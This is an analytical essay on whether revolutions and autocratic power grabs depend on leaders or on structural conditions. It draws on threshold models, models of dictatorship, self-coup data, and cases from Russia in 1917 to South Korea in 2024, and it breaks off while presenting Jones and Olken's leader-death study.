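The sociologist Theda Skocpol made the best-known case that revolutions depend more on structural conditions than on leaders in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which compares France, Russia and China. She argued that each monarchy faced stronger rivals abroad and could not raise enough money to compete with them, because landowners resisted reform or the economy was too backward. When the administration and army broke down, peasants with long-standing grievances could rebel without soldiers crushing them. She contrasted Russia in 1905, when the army survived the war with Japan and suppressed widespread strikes and peasant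 revolts, with Russia in 1917, when the First World War had worn the army out.

Jack Goldstone, another sociologist, traced early modern revolutions to population growth in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). Prices rose faster than tax revenue, too many ambitious men competed for too few posts, and the towns filled with poor young people. He and his colleagues later built a forecasting model from a few features of each country, such as regime type and infant mortality. The model was about 80% accurate at distinguishing countries that were two years away from serious instability from those that were stable. That accuracy may not hold for revolutions alone, because instability here also includes civil wars and the collapse of democracies.

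The Iranian revolution is hard for structural theories to explain, because the Shah had not lost a war and had oil money. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) argues that oil and gas revenue should discourage nonviolent campaigns, because potential organisers expect to lose. It also cites the sociologist Charles Kurzman's finding that Iranians rose up even though objective conditions did not favour success. Skocpol herself conceded in 1982 that a social movement had deliberately made the Iranian revolution.

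The political scientist Eric Selbin studied Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Grenada and argued that revolutions depend on people's choices, on their shared memories of earlier revolts, and on leaders who can turn both into a plan. But all four revolutions took power, so they can't show how often equally gifted leaders failed.

### Why a protest of one can become a protest of ten

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, offered an explanation of why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. Citizens who dislike a government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, a person sides openly with the opposition if

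*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

*S* is the share of society that the person expects to oppose the government openly, with influential people counting for more. *F* is the reward for being known as an opponent and *f* the reward for being known as a supporter, and each grows with the size of that side. *x* is the person's private opinion, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest about it. The benefits of the revolution do not appear because one person's stance hardly affects whether it happens.

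A person's threshold is the level of opposition at which the two sides of the formula are equal. Unlike the officers in the simple coordination game described earlier, Kuran's citizens have different thresholds. Suppose ten people have the thresholds below, where each number is how many others must already be protesting before that person joins.

| | Thresholds | Final size of protest |
| --- | --- | --- |
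| Starting point | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| One threshold falls from 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| One threshold falls from 3 to 2 instead | 0, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

At first, one person protests regardless of what others do, but nobody is willing to be second. Then one of the people with a threshold of 2 has a bad encounter with an official and now needs only one other protester to join. That makes two protesters, which is enough for the next person, and each new protester prompts another to join until all ten are protesting. In Kuran's version, which Helbing restates in *Mentos Regimes*, the most loyal person has a threshold of 10, so the protest stops at nine.

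Just before the change, an outside observer would see one protester and nine apparently contented citizens. Afterwards, a historian could collect sincere complaints from most of the ten and conclude that the revolt had been coming for years.

The example also shows that persuasive skill does not reliably bring success in the model. Suppose an organiser can talk to one of the nine people who are not protesting and lower that person's threshold by one. This would start the cascade with only two of the nine. An organiser who could lower a threshold by three would succeed with four, so tripling persuasive power raises the chance of success from 22% to 44% if the organiser picks someone at random. But the weaker organiser would succeed every time if he knew everyone's threshold, so knowing whom to persuade matters more here than being very persuasive.

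That knowledge is hard to get because people hide it. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged Iran an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, publicly promised that the monarchy was about to fall. But according to Kuran, Khomeini told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive, and as late as December his aides were looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa ran out.

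Khomeini still matters in Kuran's account. A leader can convince people that the opposition is larger than it looks, change what they privately want, or make joining more rewarding. Khomeini did all three, promising different things to the devout, the poor and the Marxists. How much a leader can achieve in these ways depends on the distribution of opinion. In one of Kuran's examples, no claim about the opposition's size could start a revolution, because too few people would join even if they believed it. After private opinion turns against the government, a leader could start one by convincing people that more than half of society was openly opposed. If the rewards for loyalty then weaken as well, convincing them that a fifth was openly opposed would be enough.

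Kuran thinks that a whole generation of talented revolutionaries can have little effect. But he also rejects Friedrich Engels's claim that, without Napoleon, "another would have been found". Nobody understands what produces great leaders well enough to know that one will appear, and a great leader who does appear may join the government and save it.

Thresholds might be less fragile in a real country than among ten people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced the idea in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using two crowds of 100 people that differ in a single person. All 100 riot in one crowd, and only one person riots in the other. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) states the general condition for everyone to join. At every level of participation below 100%, the number of people with thresholds at or below that level must be greater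 than the level itself.

Macy and Evtushenko then let people sometimes act before their threshold was reached or hold back after it was, with an average error rate of about 3%. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, especially in larger groups. In a crowd of thousands, somebody will probably act early and fill a small gap in the thresholds. Random behaviour can even start a cascade when there is no natural instigator. If real crowds behave this way, the overall spread of discontent matters more than any one person's act, and a movement can sometimes begin without a leader.

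### Do failed forecasts show that leaders matter?

Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015), in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, tested four kinds of explanation: grievances, economic modernisation, the resources available to organisers, and political opportunity, meaning openings in the political system. They judged each by how well it predicted cases not used to build the model, and political opportunity did best. They then combined the strongest predictors to forecast major nonviolent uprisings in 2011 and 2012, including the Arab Spring, with mixed results. They suggest that scholars should therefore give more weight to agency, the choices people make, and less to structure.

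Their inference goes too far if agency means skill. Structural data would also fail to predict the revolt in the ten-person example, but the cause there was one person's bad day. Forecasts can fail because leaders matter, because luck matters, or because nobody can measure hidden opinions. The organisers of the 2004 Orange Revolution in Kyiv worried at first that too few people had come, and were surprised when the crowd grew to about 200,000.

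Tight control of information may make such surprises more common. Using data on autocracies, Helbing estimates that the most closed have about 1.5 protests a year per million people and the least closed have about 5.6. But he argues that protests in closed countries should spread faster, since each one reveals more about what others think. His evidence for the faster spread is a computer simulation.

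### Skills or conditions?

Peter Ackerman, of the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, made the fullest case for skill at an Oxford conference. In *Skills or Conditions*, Ackerman (2007) favored skills "clearly but not exclusively". The skills he meant were uniting a population behind shared goals, varying tactics so that the authorities can't prepare for them, and keeping protesters from using violence that would justify repression.

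Ackerman argued that analysts who start from conditions wrongly treat the opposition's options as fixed and the government's strength as constant. A ruler needs people to pay taxes, study and work, and force is better at stopping people from acting than at making them do these things. Ackerman compared the contest to five basketball champions playing 500 schoolboys on 100 courts at once. The champions would win any single game, but they can't play on every court. He pointed to Chile in 1988, where General Pinochet called a plebiscite that he was expected to win or steal. The opposition's own count showed that Pinochet had lost, and his fellow junta members abandoned him.

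Ackerman said that a better leader or a burst of training might improve the odds over time but would not suddenly bring victory in Belarus, Burma or Cuba. He also expected governments to learn from one another. These qualifications make his position hard to refute, because an analyst can attribute a movement's defeat to bad conditions or to an abler government. Most of his examples are victories, and he infers the movements' skill from the fact that they won. To test his claim, someone would have to rate movements' planning and discipline before the result was known.

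Ackerman later said that *Why Civil Resistance Works* had confirmed his view. In that 2008 article, Stephan and Chenoweth studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and reported that major nonviolent campaigns had succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Movements choose their method, so if that choice doubles their chances, decisions matter a great deal. But by the rough calculation used earlier for rival armed forces, a gap of this size accounts for only about 8% of the variance in outcomes.

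Nonviolent campaigns may succeed more often than violent ones because their causes have broader appeal, rather than because of their method. Dahl, Gates and colleagues (2021), in *Violent and nonviolent tactics*, point out that any cause can attract only so many supporters. Nearly everyone might join a campaign against a hated dictator, but few will join one for a small minority's independence. Movements that can draw large crowds have more reason to choose nonviolence. Suppose, for illustration, that causes with broad appeal succeed 60% of the time and narrow ones 20%, whatever their tactics. If five in six nonviolent campaigns had broad appeal, compared with about one in seven violent campaigns, the success rates would be 53% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones, even though the method made no difference.

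Researchers were still debating the statistical evidence for nonviolence's advantage in 2026. Holbein and Crabtree (2026), in *Is Peaceful Resistance Really Better?*, found that the advantage did not hold under modest changes to the statistical model. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for a large general advantage, though this does not show that nonviolence fails. Chenoweth and Stephan defended the evidence as "surprisingly strong" in an August 2026 working paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*.

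Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) puts their success rate at about 65% in the 1990s and below 34% after 2010, when about 8% of violent campaigns succeeded. Nonviolent campaigns had become smaller on average, relied more on street demonstrations than on strikes, and faced governments that had learned to divide them.

The fall in success rates in the decade after 2010 is a problem for a simple version of Ackerman's argument. He expected globalisation to spread skills and make conditions matter less, and by 2007 activists in more than 25 countries had asked his centre for information. Governments may have improved faster than movements did, in which case skill still matters, but only relative to the opponent's. Social media may also have made organising easier and so led people to launch campaigns with worse prospects,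 which would lower the success rate even if nobody had become less able. *Pillars of protest*, a report for the Norwegian aid agency Norad, says research is still inconclusive on whether international efforts can help pro-democracy forces.

Newer datasets allow finer comparisons. The political scientist Mark Beissinger lists 345 revolutionary episodes between 1900 and 2014. He includes only cases where civilians mounted something like a siege of their government to force it out and change the political or social order, according to *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* (Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025). That paper's own dataset covers 1,452 movements from 1789 to 2019, including movements for reform and, from 1900, movements in support of the government.

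Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues find that nonviolent movements tend to lead to democracy after 1900 but not before. The link holds for movements dominated by students, workers or intellectuals. It does not hold for those dominated by the urban middle classes, peasants or soldiers, or for those with nationalist or conservative ideologies. These results concern democracy, which does not always follow the fall of a government, but they suggest that the same tactics work differently depending on who uses them and when. Organisers have only partial control over who takes part, since they can recruit more students but cannot create an industrial working class in a mostly rural country.

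### Can a movement win over the army?

According to Carter's review of popular uprisings, *People Power Since 1980*, winning over some of the security services is among the conditions for success that writers on civil resistance stress most. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* examines 36 successful nonviolent revolts since 1945 and describes armed forces as veto players that can save a ruler, side with the crowd or broker a deal. It also argues that the larger and more open the army's role, the less democratic the result.

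Movements try to get soldiers and police to defect. Khomeini told his followers to appeal to soldiers' hearts even if the soldiers fired on them. In Ukraine, according to Ackerman, opposition activists spent months meeting army and secret service commanders, who then refused orders to clear the centre of Kyiv in 2004. He contrasts this with Lenin's belief in 1905 that shooting at the tsar's soldiers would encourage them to desert, when in fact it discouraged them.

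But soldiers can also defect because an uprising is already winning. In Romania in December 1989, as *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes, the army reluctantly suppressed protesters until it realised the regime was beyond saving. Meanwhile, lower-ranking members of the communist elite, who had already been plotting with retired generals, used the uprising to take power. In the Philippines in 1986, the crowd protected soldiers who had already rebelled. A researcher who simply compared uprisings with and without defections would credit the movement for the defections in both cases.

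Soldiers' backgrounds and careers also limit what protesters can achieve. Conscripts from the same neighborhoods as the protesters are easier to win over than guards who owe their jobs to the ruler. The government usually chooses which troops face the crowd, but it can make the mistake of sending those who are easier to win over.

### Russia in 1917

The Russian government made that mistake in February 1917. The regiments that normally protected the tsar in Petrograd, the capital, were at the front, and most of their replacements were new recruits whose mood was closer to that of civilians. On 23 February, by the old Russian calendar, people queued for bread because of rumours of a food shortage. Another 20,000 workers were outside after being locked out of a large industrial complex, off-duty soldiers were looking for amusement, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day.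 The crowds merged, the recruits sent to control them changed sides, and the monarchy fell within days.

No party planned the February revolution of 1917. Early that year Lenin, the leader of the Bolshevik party, told an audience in Switzerland that older people like himself would not live to see Russia's great revolution. Sidney Hook considered the February revolution inevitable, but Kuran's account makes at least its date look accidental. Russia's wartime troubles made some upheaval likely, but it is much less clear that the monarchy had to fall that week, or before the war ended.

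The October revolution is a better test of leadership. Lenin returned in April, after Germany let him cross its territory, and found leading Bolsheviks, including Stalin, offering conditional support to the new Provisional Government. He demanded that the party oppose it and campaign for all power to pass to the soviets, councils elected by workers and soldiers. The party's Petrograd committee rejected his proposals by 13 votes to 2, but within weeks a party conference had adopted most of them. In the autumn, from hiding, he pressed the party's leaders to take power by force. They agreed on 10 October by 10 votes to 2, and the Bolsheviks seized the capital on 25 October.

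Leon Trotsky, who directed much of the Bolshevik seizure of power, concluded that Lenin had been indispensable. In his *History of the Russian Revolution* he called Lenin a link in a chain of historical causes, but a great one. He thought that without Lenin, a confused and divided party might have missed its chance for many years. In his diary in 1935 he wrote more bluntly that the October revolution would have happened without him if Lenin had been there, but not if both had been absent.

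Trotsky had reasons to stress the revolution's dependence on Lenin. He was in exile and at odds with Stalin, who had been on the wrong side of the argument in March 1917. Trotsky's biographer Isaac Deutscher thought the claim fit poorly with Trotsky's Marxism. He argued, much as Plekhanov had about Napoleon, that Lenin's prominence kept others from showing whether they could have filled his role.

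Supporters of the structural view can also point to how little resistance the Bolsheviks faced. Soldiers were deserting and peasants were seizing land. General Kornilov's failed move on the capital in August discredited the army's command, and the Bolsheviks then won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets. By October hardly any troops in Petrograd would fight for the Provisional Government.

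These facts are strong evidence that the Provisional Government would have fallen without Lenin, but much weaker evidence that the Bolsheviks would have replaced it and ruled alone without him. Many delegates to the national congress of soviets that met on 25 October wanted a coalition of socialist parties, and the congress might have formed one if it had taken power without an insurrection.

Trotsky's claim is true only if nobody else could have changed the party's course, the opportunity would soon have passed, and the Bolsheviks could not have come to rule without seizing power early. If each of these had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all three would be about 34%. There is fairly good evidence that the opportunity would soon have passed. The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote in the national election that began in November, well behind the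 Socialist Revolutionaries, and they would have found it harder to claim power after losing. The structural reply to Trotsky holds only if there was a capable substitute or the opportunity would have lasted longer, unless the reply is only about the fall of the Provisional Government.

Trotsky was the obvious substitute for Lenin. He was a celebrated speaker and had argued for more than a decade that Russian workers could take power without waiting for capitalism to mature. But he returned to Russia only in May and joined the Bolsheviks that summer. In the same diary entry, he doubted that he could have overcome the Bolshevik leaders' resistance without Lenin. Lenin's judgement and persistence plainly mattered, but so did his position as founder and leader of the party he had to persuade.

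## Why do some rulers turn an office into personal rule while others fail?

When the Bolshevik leaders met on 10 October 1917, Lenin had to persuade colleagues who were free to outvote him. Two of them, Grigori Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, voted against his plan to seize power, and both went on to sit in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Stalin had them shot in August 1936, by which time he had got rid of all the colleagues who could outvote him.

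A ruler who tries to turn his office into personal rule has an advantage over most coup plotters because he already holds the top office. He mostly has to overcome the generals, ministers and party bosses who helped him into power and could still remove him. These allies have strong reasons to stop him, so it is puzzling that they often fail.

### How small grabs add up

No court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, because a court with that power would be a check on all of them. The allies' only real protection is the threat of a coup. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), the political scientist Milan Svolik models how a dictator uses his position to gain power at his allies' expense while they try to deter him with this threat. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the allies can still carry out the threat, and established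 once the dictator has gained so much power that they can't.

*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) helps explain why allies might let this happen. Part of the reason is secrecy. In the paper's model, the government has benefits to share in good years and nothing in bad ones, and the allies can't be sure which kind of year it is. Suppose one year in five is bad, and the ruler cheats in one good year out of ten by pretending it is bad. Over a century the allies would receive nothing 28 times, 20 because there was nothing to share and 8 because he cheated. If they rebelled every time, about seven in ten rebellions would be against a ruler who had told the truth.

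Even allies who are certain that he cheated must judge whether enough others will join them. An ally who stays loyal receives *b* if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. An ally who rebels receives *t*, the challenger's offer, but suffers a punishment *r* if the rebellion fails. It succeeds if more than a share *q* of the allies join. As in the global game described earlier, each ally has a slightly different impression of the offer, and an ally on the borderline thinks that any share of the others is equally likely to join. For that ally the chance of failure is *q*, so loyalty is worth *qb* and rebellion is worth *t* − *qr*. The two are equal when:

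*t* = *q*(*b* + *r*)

Allies rebel only if the challenger offers more than this. The numbers in the table below are illustrative. The punishment is 2, and loyal allies receive 1 from a ruler who pays them and 0 from one who cheats.

| Share of allies a rebellion needs | Offer needed against a ruler who pays | Offer needed against a ruler who cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
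| 80% | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Suppose a challenger can offer a ruler's allies a fixed reward for rebelling. While a rebellion needs the support of 40% of the allies to succeed, they will overthrow a ruler who cheats them and keep one who pays them, so he has a good reason to pay. If he then replaces a few commanders with his own men, so that a rebellion needs 60%, the same offer is too small to bring him down even if he cheats. He can keep everything for himself and spend some of it on more loyal commanders.

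The allies would do best to rebel over those first few commanders, but that grab takes very little from them. If they lose a tenth of their benefits, the offer needed for a rebellion falls only from 1.2 to 1.16. Allies who looked further ahead would also count later losses, but they would have to be confident that those losses were coming and that the other allies expected them too. Every government also changes its commanders from time to time, so each ally can find an innocent explanation for the changes.

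Regular meetings of a council, politburo or legislature reduce the secrecy, because allies can compare what they know and will notice if the ruler breaks the rules. Boix and Svolik argue that such bodies make shared rule last longer, but only while rebellion is a credible threat. Once the ruler has gained enough power relative to his allies, he can abandon these bodies.

Judgement helps a ruler decide how much power to take, when to take it and from whom, and it matters most at the start. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a ruler makes five grabs for power, and the chance that his allies overthrow him is 20% at the first, then 15%, 10%, 5% and 2%. He survives all five 57% of the time. Halving only the first risk would raise that to 64%, while halving only the last would add less than one point. A ruler able enough to halve every risk would survive 76% of the time. But more than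 half of the ordinary rulers in this example also survive all five, and a biographer could mistake their luck for skill.

### When an army or a party can stop a ruler

*How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) uses data on about 200 dictatorships since the Second World War to examine how some dictators concentrate power at the expense of other members of the elite. It stresses how united the ruler's supporters are when he takes office. The leaders of a disciplined army or party can act together to bargain with him and threaten to remove him. If they are divided, he can buy the support of one faction and use it against another. A new ruler can do little about how united his supporters already are, so their unity is a structural condition at that point, but he needs skill to see any divisions and exploit them.

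Having more powerful allies around a ruler doesn't make him easier to stop if they act separately. Suppose any one of them could stop a power grab, but acting would do him half as much harm as stopping it would do him good. A lone ally would act. If there are two and they can't coordinate, each is tempted to leave it to the other. If both act with the same probability, set so that neither could do better by changing his own, nobody acts a quarter of the time. With ten allies, nobody acts 46% of the time. A committee that meets, votes and holds its members to the result can get all ten to act together.

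For the same reason, a party can be the main obstacle to personal rule or its main instrument. *Paths to Power*, a review in Al Majalla, takes from Geddes and colleagues the lesson that an aspiring autocrat should establish a dominant party. When schooling, jobs and travel depend on membership, most people stay loyal or at least quiet, although the party fills up with opportunists. These opportunists owe their places to the ruler, whereas a party that existed before him has leaders with their own followers, who might vote him out.

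### How often incumbents succeed

Leaders who try to extend their hold on an office succeed much more often than coup plotters. Zhu lists 83 attempts to stay in office beyond the original limit between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded. John Chin and Joe Wright count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945 (*Asia Times*, December 2024). *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) uses a shorter list of self-coups and separates them by type of regime.

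| Source and type of attempt | Attempts | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu, overstaying a term | 83 | 77% |
| Asia Times, self-coups by elected leaders | 46 | over 80% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, self-coups in dictatorships | 21 | 86% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, self-coups in presidential democracies | 7 | 29% |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the last two rows only about one time in a hundred. But the last row is hard to reconcile with Chin and Wright's figure for elected leaders. The lists differ on which countries were democracies and which events were attempts, and Goldsmith, who drew on eight earlier datasets, found large discrepancies among them. Changing the definition can affect the count more than the success rate. An earlier draft of Zhu's thesis had 110 attempts instead of 83, with a success rate of 79%.

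In Zhu's data, all 28 leaders who used the most blatant methods succeeded. They abolished term limits, made themselves leader for life, delayed or cancelled elections, or installed a figurehead. Changing the rules to allow another term worked in 26 of 37 cases, and refusing to accept an election defeat failed all three times. Zhu argues that the most blatant methods succeed because only leaders who already dominate the courts, the legislature and the security forces dare to use them, which is the selection effect again.

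The perfect record for figureheads is also partly due to how Zhu selects cases. Zhu includes a case only if a standard dataset still lists the old ruler as the country's real leader. This excludes any ruler whose chosen successor took real power for himself, as João Lourenço did in Angola after 2017.

Incumbents can also test an idea before committing to it. A president can have a loyal newspaper suggest a third term, watch the reaction and deny any involvement, and no dataset will record an attempt. The political scientist Kurt Weyland avoids much of this problem in *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat* (2024) by comparing thirty populist heads of government in Latin America and Europe, whether or not they tried to seize more power. He finds that democracy survived most of them.

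According to Weyland, populists destroy democracy only where institutions are already weak and the leader has an unusual opportunity. The opportunity can be a severe crisis that the leader manages to resolve, or a windfall, usually from oil or gas, that pays for mass support. An essay in the Journal of Democracy, *Why Elected Leaders Subvert Democracy* (2026), puts more weight on inequality, which creates grievance and distrust. The two accounts are compatible, since inequality may help such leaders win office without determining how far they can dismantle democracy.

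Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue that success in a self-coup depends on the army. In the democracies they examine, the leaders who closed the legislature in Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru all had the army's support. Among those who failed, only Nayib Bukele of El Salvador, in 2020, had it. But soldiers also abandon leaders who are already losing. In Ecuador in 2005, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to remove the supreme court, and congress voted to depose him. The army withdrew its support only when he refused to leave.

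### The same person in a different position

Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, tried to take over France by force three times. At Strasbourg in 1836 an artillery regiment joined him, but the infantry did not, and the rising collapsed the same morning. In 1840 he landed near Boulogne with a few dozen men, failed again and was sentenced to life in prison, but he escaped in 1846. The revolution of 1848 then gave every adult man the vote, and that December he won the presidency with about three quarters of the votes. On 2 December 1851 he sent troops to occupy Paris, dissolved the assembly and had its leading members arrested, and a year later he became emperor.

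He prepared the third attempt much as Svolik's model describes. In January 1851 he dismissed General Changarnier, who commanded the troops in Paris and was close to the assembly's monarchist majority. The assembly protested but could not get him back. In November it considered a proposal to confirm its right to call on soldiers for its own defence. Many republicans helped defeat it because they feared the monarchists more than they feared the president. When he made his attempt two weeks later, the assembly had no troops to call on.

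Hitler's two attempts show a similar contrast. In 1923 he depended on the men who commanded Bavaria's army and police, and they turned on him. Within weeks of Hitler becoming chancellor in January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring controlled the police in Prussia, the largest German state. An emergency decree suspended civil liberties in February. In March, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, the Reichstag gave the cabinet power to make laws. By July the Nazi party was the only legal one. In June 1934 Hitler had the leaders of his own stormtroopers killed, along with two generals. The army accepted the killings because the stormtroopers were its rivals, and in August its soldiers swore a personal oath to Hitler.

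Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez failed to seize power in Venezuela in February 1992, and the government allowed him to tell his men on television to lay down their arms. The broadcast made him famous. He won the presidency in December 1998, and the next year an assembly full of his supporters wrote a new constitution. A coup in April 2002 removed him for only two days. In 2007 he lost a referendum that would have abolished presidential term limits, but he was still president and could try again far more easily than most failed coup plotters can. He held another referendum in 2009 and won it.

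All three men did far better once they held office, but by then they were also older and better known, they had learned from their failures, and their countries had changed.

Louis-Napoléon's case offers some evidence about the role of experience. By 1840 he had already failed once and had four years to think about it, yet he still had no position inside the state, and he failed again. Experience might still have mattered by changing his route to power, as when Hitler turned to elections after 1923. If so, judgement contributed to Louis-Napoléon's later success by bringing him to a stronger position.

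Fame did help Louis-Napoléon and Chávez get elected. But Louis-Napoléon already had the most famous surname in France in 1836. It became much more useful in 1848, when a revolution he had done nothing to bring about gave the vote to millions of people, who could then choose a name they knew.

The gap is also so large that learning is unlikely to explain all of it. Combat officers, like Chávez in 1992, succeed in 29% of their attempts, while the incumbents in Zhu's data succeed in 77%. This difference is about as large as the one between combat and elite officers, and in the illustrative model it is far too large for a few years of learning to close, though selection affects both rates.

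Choosing these three men is also a problem, because they are famous for having eventually succeeded. Gutiérrez, the Ecuadorian president whom congress deposed in 2005, had a career very like Chávez's until then. He was a colonel who joined a coup in January 2000 and won the presidency two years later. But he governed with a tiny party and alliances in congress that kept breaking down, while Chávez had an assembly that his supporters controlled and, later, the income from an oil boom.

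Bukele's case comes closer to a fair test, because he held the same office in both attempts and they were only fifteen months apart. In February 2020 he entered the legislature with about fifty armed soldiers and police and gave its members a week to approve a security loan. The supreme court ruled against him and he backed down. A year later his party won two thirds of the seats. On its first day in May 2021, the new assembly dismissed the attorney general and the judges of the constitutional court. The new judges allowed Bukele to run for a second consecutive term, which he won in 2024. He may have learned something from the first failure, but his party's majority is enough to explain why the second attempt succeeded. His popularity won the party those seats, and some of it was surely his own doing.

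### Different people in similar positions

Presidents Alberto Fujimori of Peru and Jorge Serrano of Guatemala both faced hostile legislatures that their parties did not control. On 5 April 1992 Fujimori closed the Peruvian congress, and tanks surrounded the building to keep its members out. Most Peruvians approved, according to polls. Thirteen months later Serrano tried much the same, while facing a corruption investigation that could have led to his impeachment. The constitutional court ruled against him, business leaders turned against him and the United States threatened to withdraw trade benefits. The army hesitated for a week and then told him to leave office.

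Weyland's conditions explain the difference fairly well. Peru and Guatemala both had weak institutions, but Fujimori had brought down hyperinflation and was fighting a feared insurgency, the Shining Path, while Serrano had no comparable achievement. Ending hyperinflation takes some skill, though, so the condition depends partly on the leader. It is also hard to tell whether a crisis can be resolved until someone has resolved it.

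Fujimori had also prepared the army through his adviser Vladimiro Montesinos, who had spent almost two years placing friendly officers in the high command. Serrano might have done better with the same preparation, or a better judge of his chances might not have moved against congress. A later case in Peru suggests that the method was not enough without the support. In December 2022 President Pedro Castillo announced that he was dissolving congress, a few hours before it was due to vote on impeaching him. The army refused to help, and congress removed him the same day.

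President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, where the opposition had been blocking his programme. Members climbed over fences, and 190 of the 300 reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon backed down before dawn. Chin and Wright find it very unusual that he seems to have acted without first securing the support of his own party's leaders. Those leaders joined the opposition, and 18 of the party's 108 Assembly members voted to end martial law.

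Better execution might have changed the outcome that night. The constitution requires a majority of all members, or 151, to lift martial law, and 190 voted to do so. The soldiers would have had to keep out only 40 more members to prevent a majority, which a larger or earlier deployment could perhaps have done. Eighteen of the votes came from Yoon's own party, but the other 172 were enough without them.

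It is much less likely that better execution would have kept Yoon in power. The assembly could have met somewhere else, crowds had already gathered, and the soldiers at the building had seemed reluctant to use force against them. Park Chung-hee's self-coup in South Korea succeeded in 1972, but he was a general who had already ruled the country for eleven years. By 2024 South Koreans had lived in a democracy for more than three decades. Yoon had a president's formal powers, but neither of Weyland's conditions was present. Eleven days after he declared martial law, the assembly impeached him. This time it needed votes from his own party, because the opposition's 192 seats fell short of the 200 required.

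### Stalin and the secretary's office

In *Personality and Power* (2022), the historian Ian Kershaw compares twelve European leaders and proposes that a leader has the greatest scope during or just after an upheaval that has broken existing structures of rule. In his account, single-minded pursuit of a goal, combined with tactical skill, helps one person stand out. How much power a leader later holds depends heavily on how they took power, the first phase of consolidation, and support from other powerful groups. Democratic government restricts leaders the most. These propositions fit Stalin closely, but Kershaw chose leaders who had a large effect, so his cases can't show how often similar upheavals produced nobody like them.

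*And Then There Was One!* (Svolik, 2012) describes how Stalin began as an obscure figure among more brilliant revolutionaries, defeated his rivals in the leadership one after another and finally brought the main Soviet institutions under his control. Before his rise, the revolution and civil war had destroyed the old state, and in 1921 the Communist party banned organised factions among its members. Anyone who organised against its leadership could then be accused of breaking party discipline.

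In April 1922 Stalin became the party's general secretary, a post his colleagues considered mainly administrative. His staff had a large say in choosing local party secretaries. Those secretaries did much to decide who went to the party congress, which elected the Central Committee, which in turn elected the Politburo. Each appointment was minor, but together they gave Stalin growing influence over the people who could dismiss him.

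In notes dictated in the winter of 1922–23, Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power and proposed removing him as general secretary. When party leaders considered the notes in May 1924, after Lenin's death, Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin keep his job because they were more afraid of Trotsky. Stalin then joined Nikolai Bukharin to defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev. When Bukharin secretly approached Kamenev in July 1928, Kamenev no longer had the power to help him, and in 1929 Stalin drove Bukharin out of the Politburo too. If all these men had allied in 1924, they could almost certainly have removed Stalin.

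Nikolai Krestinsky ran the party's secretariat from 1919 to 1921 and, like Stalin later, sat in the Politburo and on the committee that handled appointments. He did not build a following that could protect him, and he lost all three positions after siding with Trotsky in a dispute over trade unions. By Greenstein's test of imagining other people in the role, this suggests that Stalin's patience and choice of allies mattered a great deal. The comparison is imperfect, because Lenin was healthy in Krestinsky's time and the party's system of appointments was less developed. Still, Stalin seems to have used his skill mainly to get more out of a post than others had, and it is hard to see how he could have used that skill without the post.

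After Stalin won, he let the institutions decay, as Boix and Svolik's argument would predict. The party congress had met every year from 1917 to 1925. After 1934 it met only twice more in his lifetime, in 1939 and 1952. According to a speech by his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, the police arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 congress, most of whom had supported Stalin against his rivals.

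Khrushchev led the party from the same office but never escaped his colleagues' control. In 1957 a majority of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to remove him, and he survived by appealing to the larger Central Committee. In October 1964 his opponents won the Central Committee's support first, and he retired without resisting. Having all lived through Stalin's terror, they had a strong reason to act while they still could.

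## How large are the measured effects of individual leaders?

Comparing Stalin with Krestinsky means guessing how each man would have done in the same job under the same conditions. Economists have tried to avoid such guesses by studying cases in which chance removed a leader, such as a fatal heart attack, which comes at a more or less random moment. Most changes of leader are unsuitable because voters dismiss governments in recessions and officers overthrow them in crises, so a country's fortunes may change along with its leader without the leader being the cause.

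### When leaders die in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They compared average growth in income per head in the five years before each death with the five years after, excluding the year of death. Growth varies a great deal anyway, so they tested whether the changes around these deaths were larger than normal.

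The variance of the changes was 31% higher than it would normally be. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, Jones and Olken's model relates this ratio, *J*, to the effect of leaders as follows:

*J* = 1 + *T*θ²/σ²

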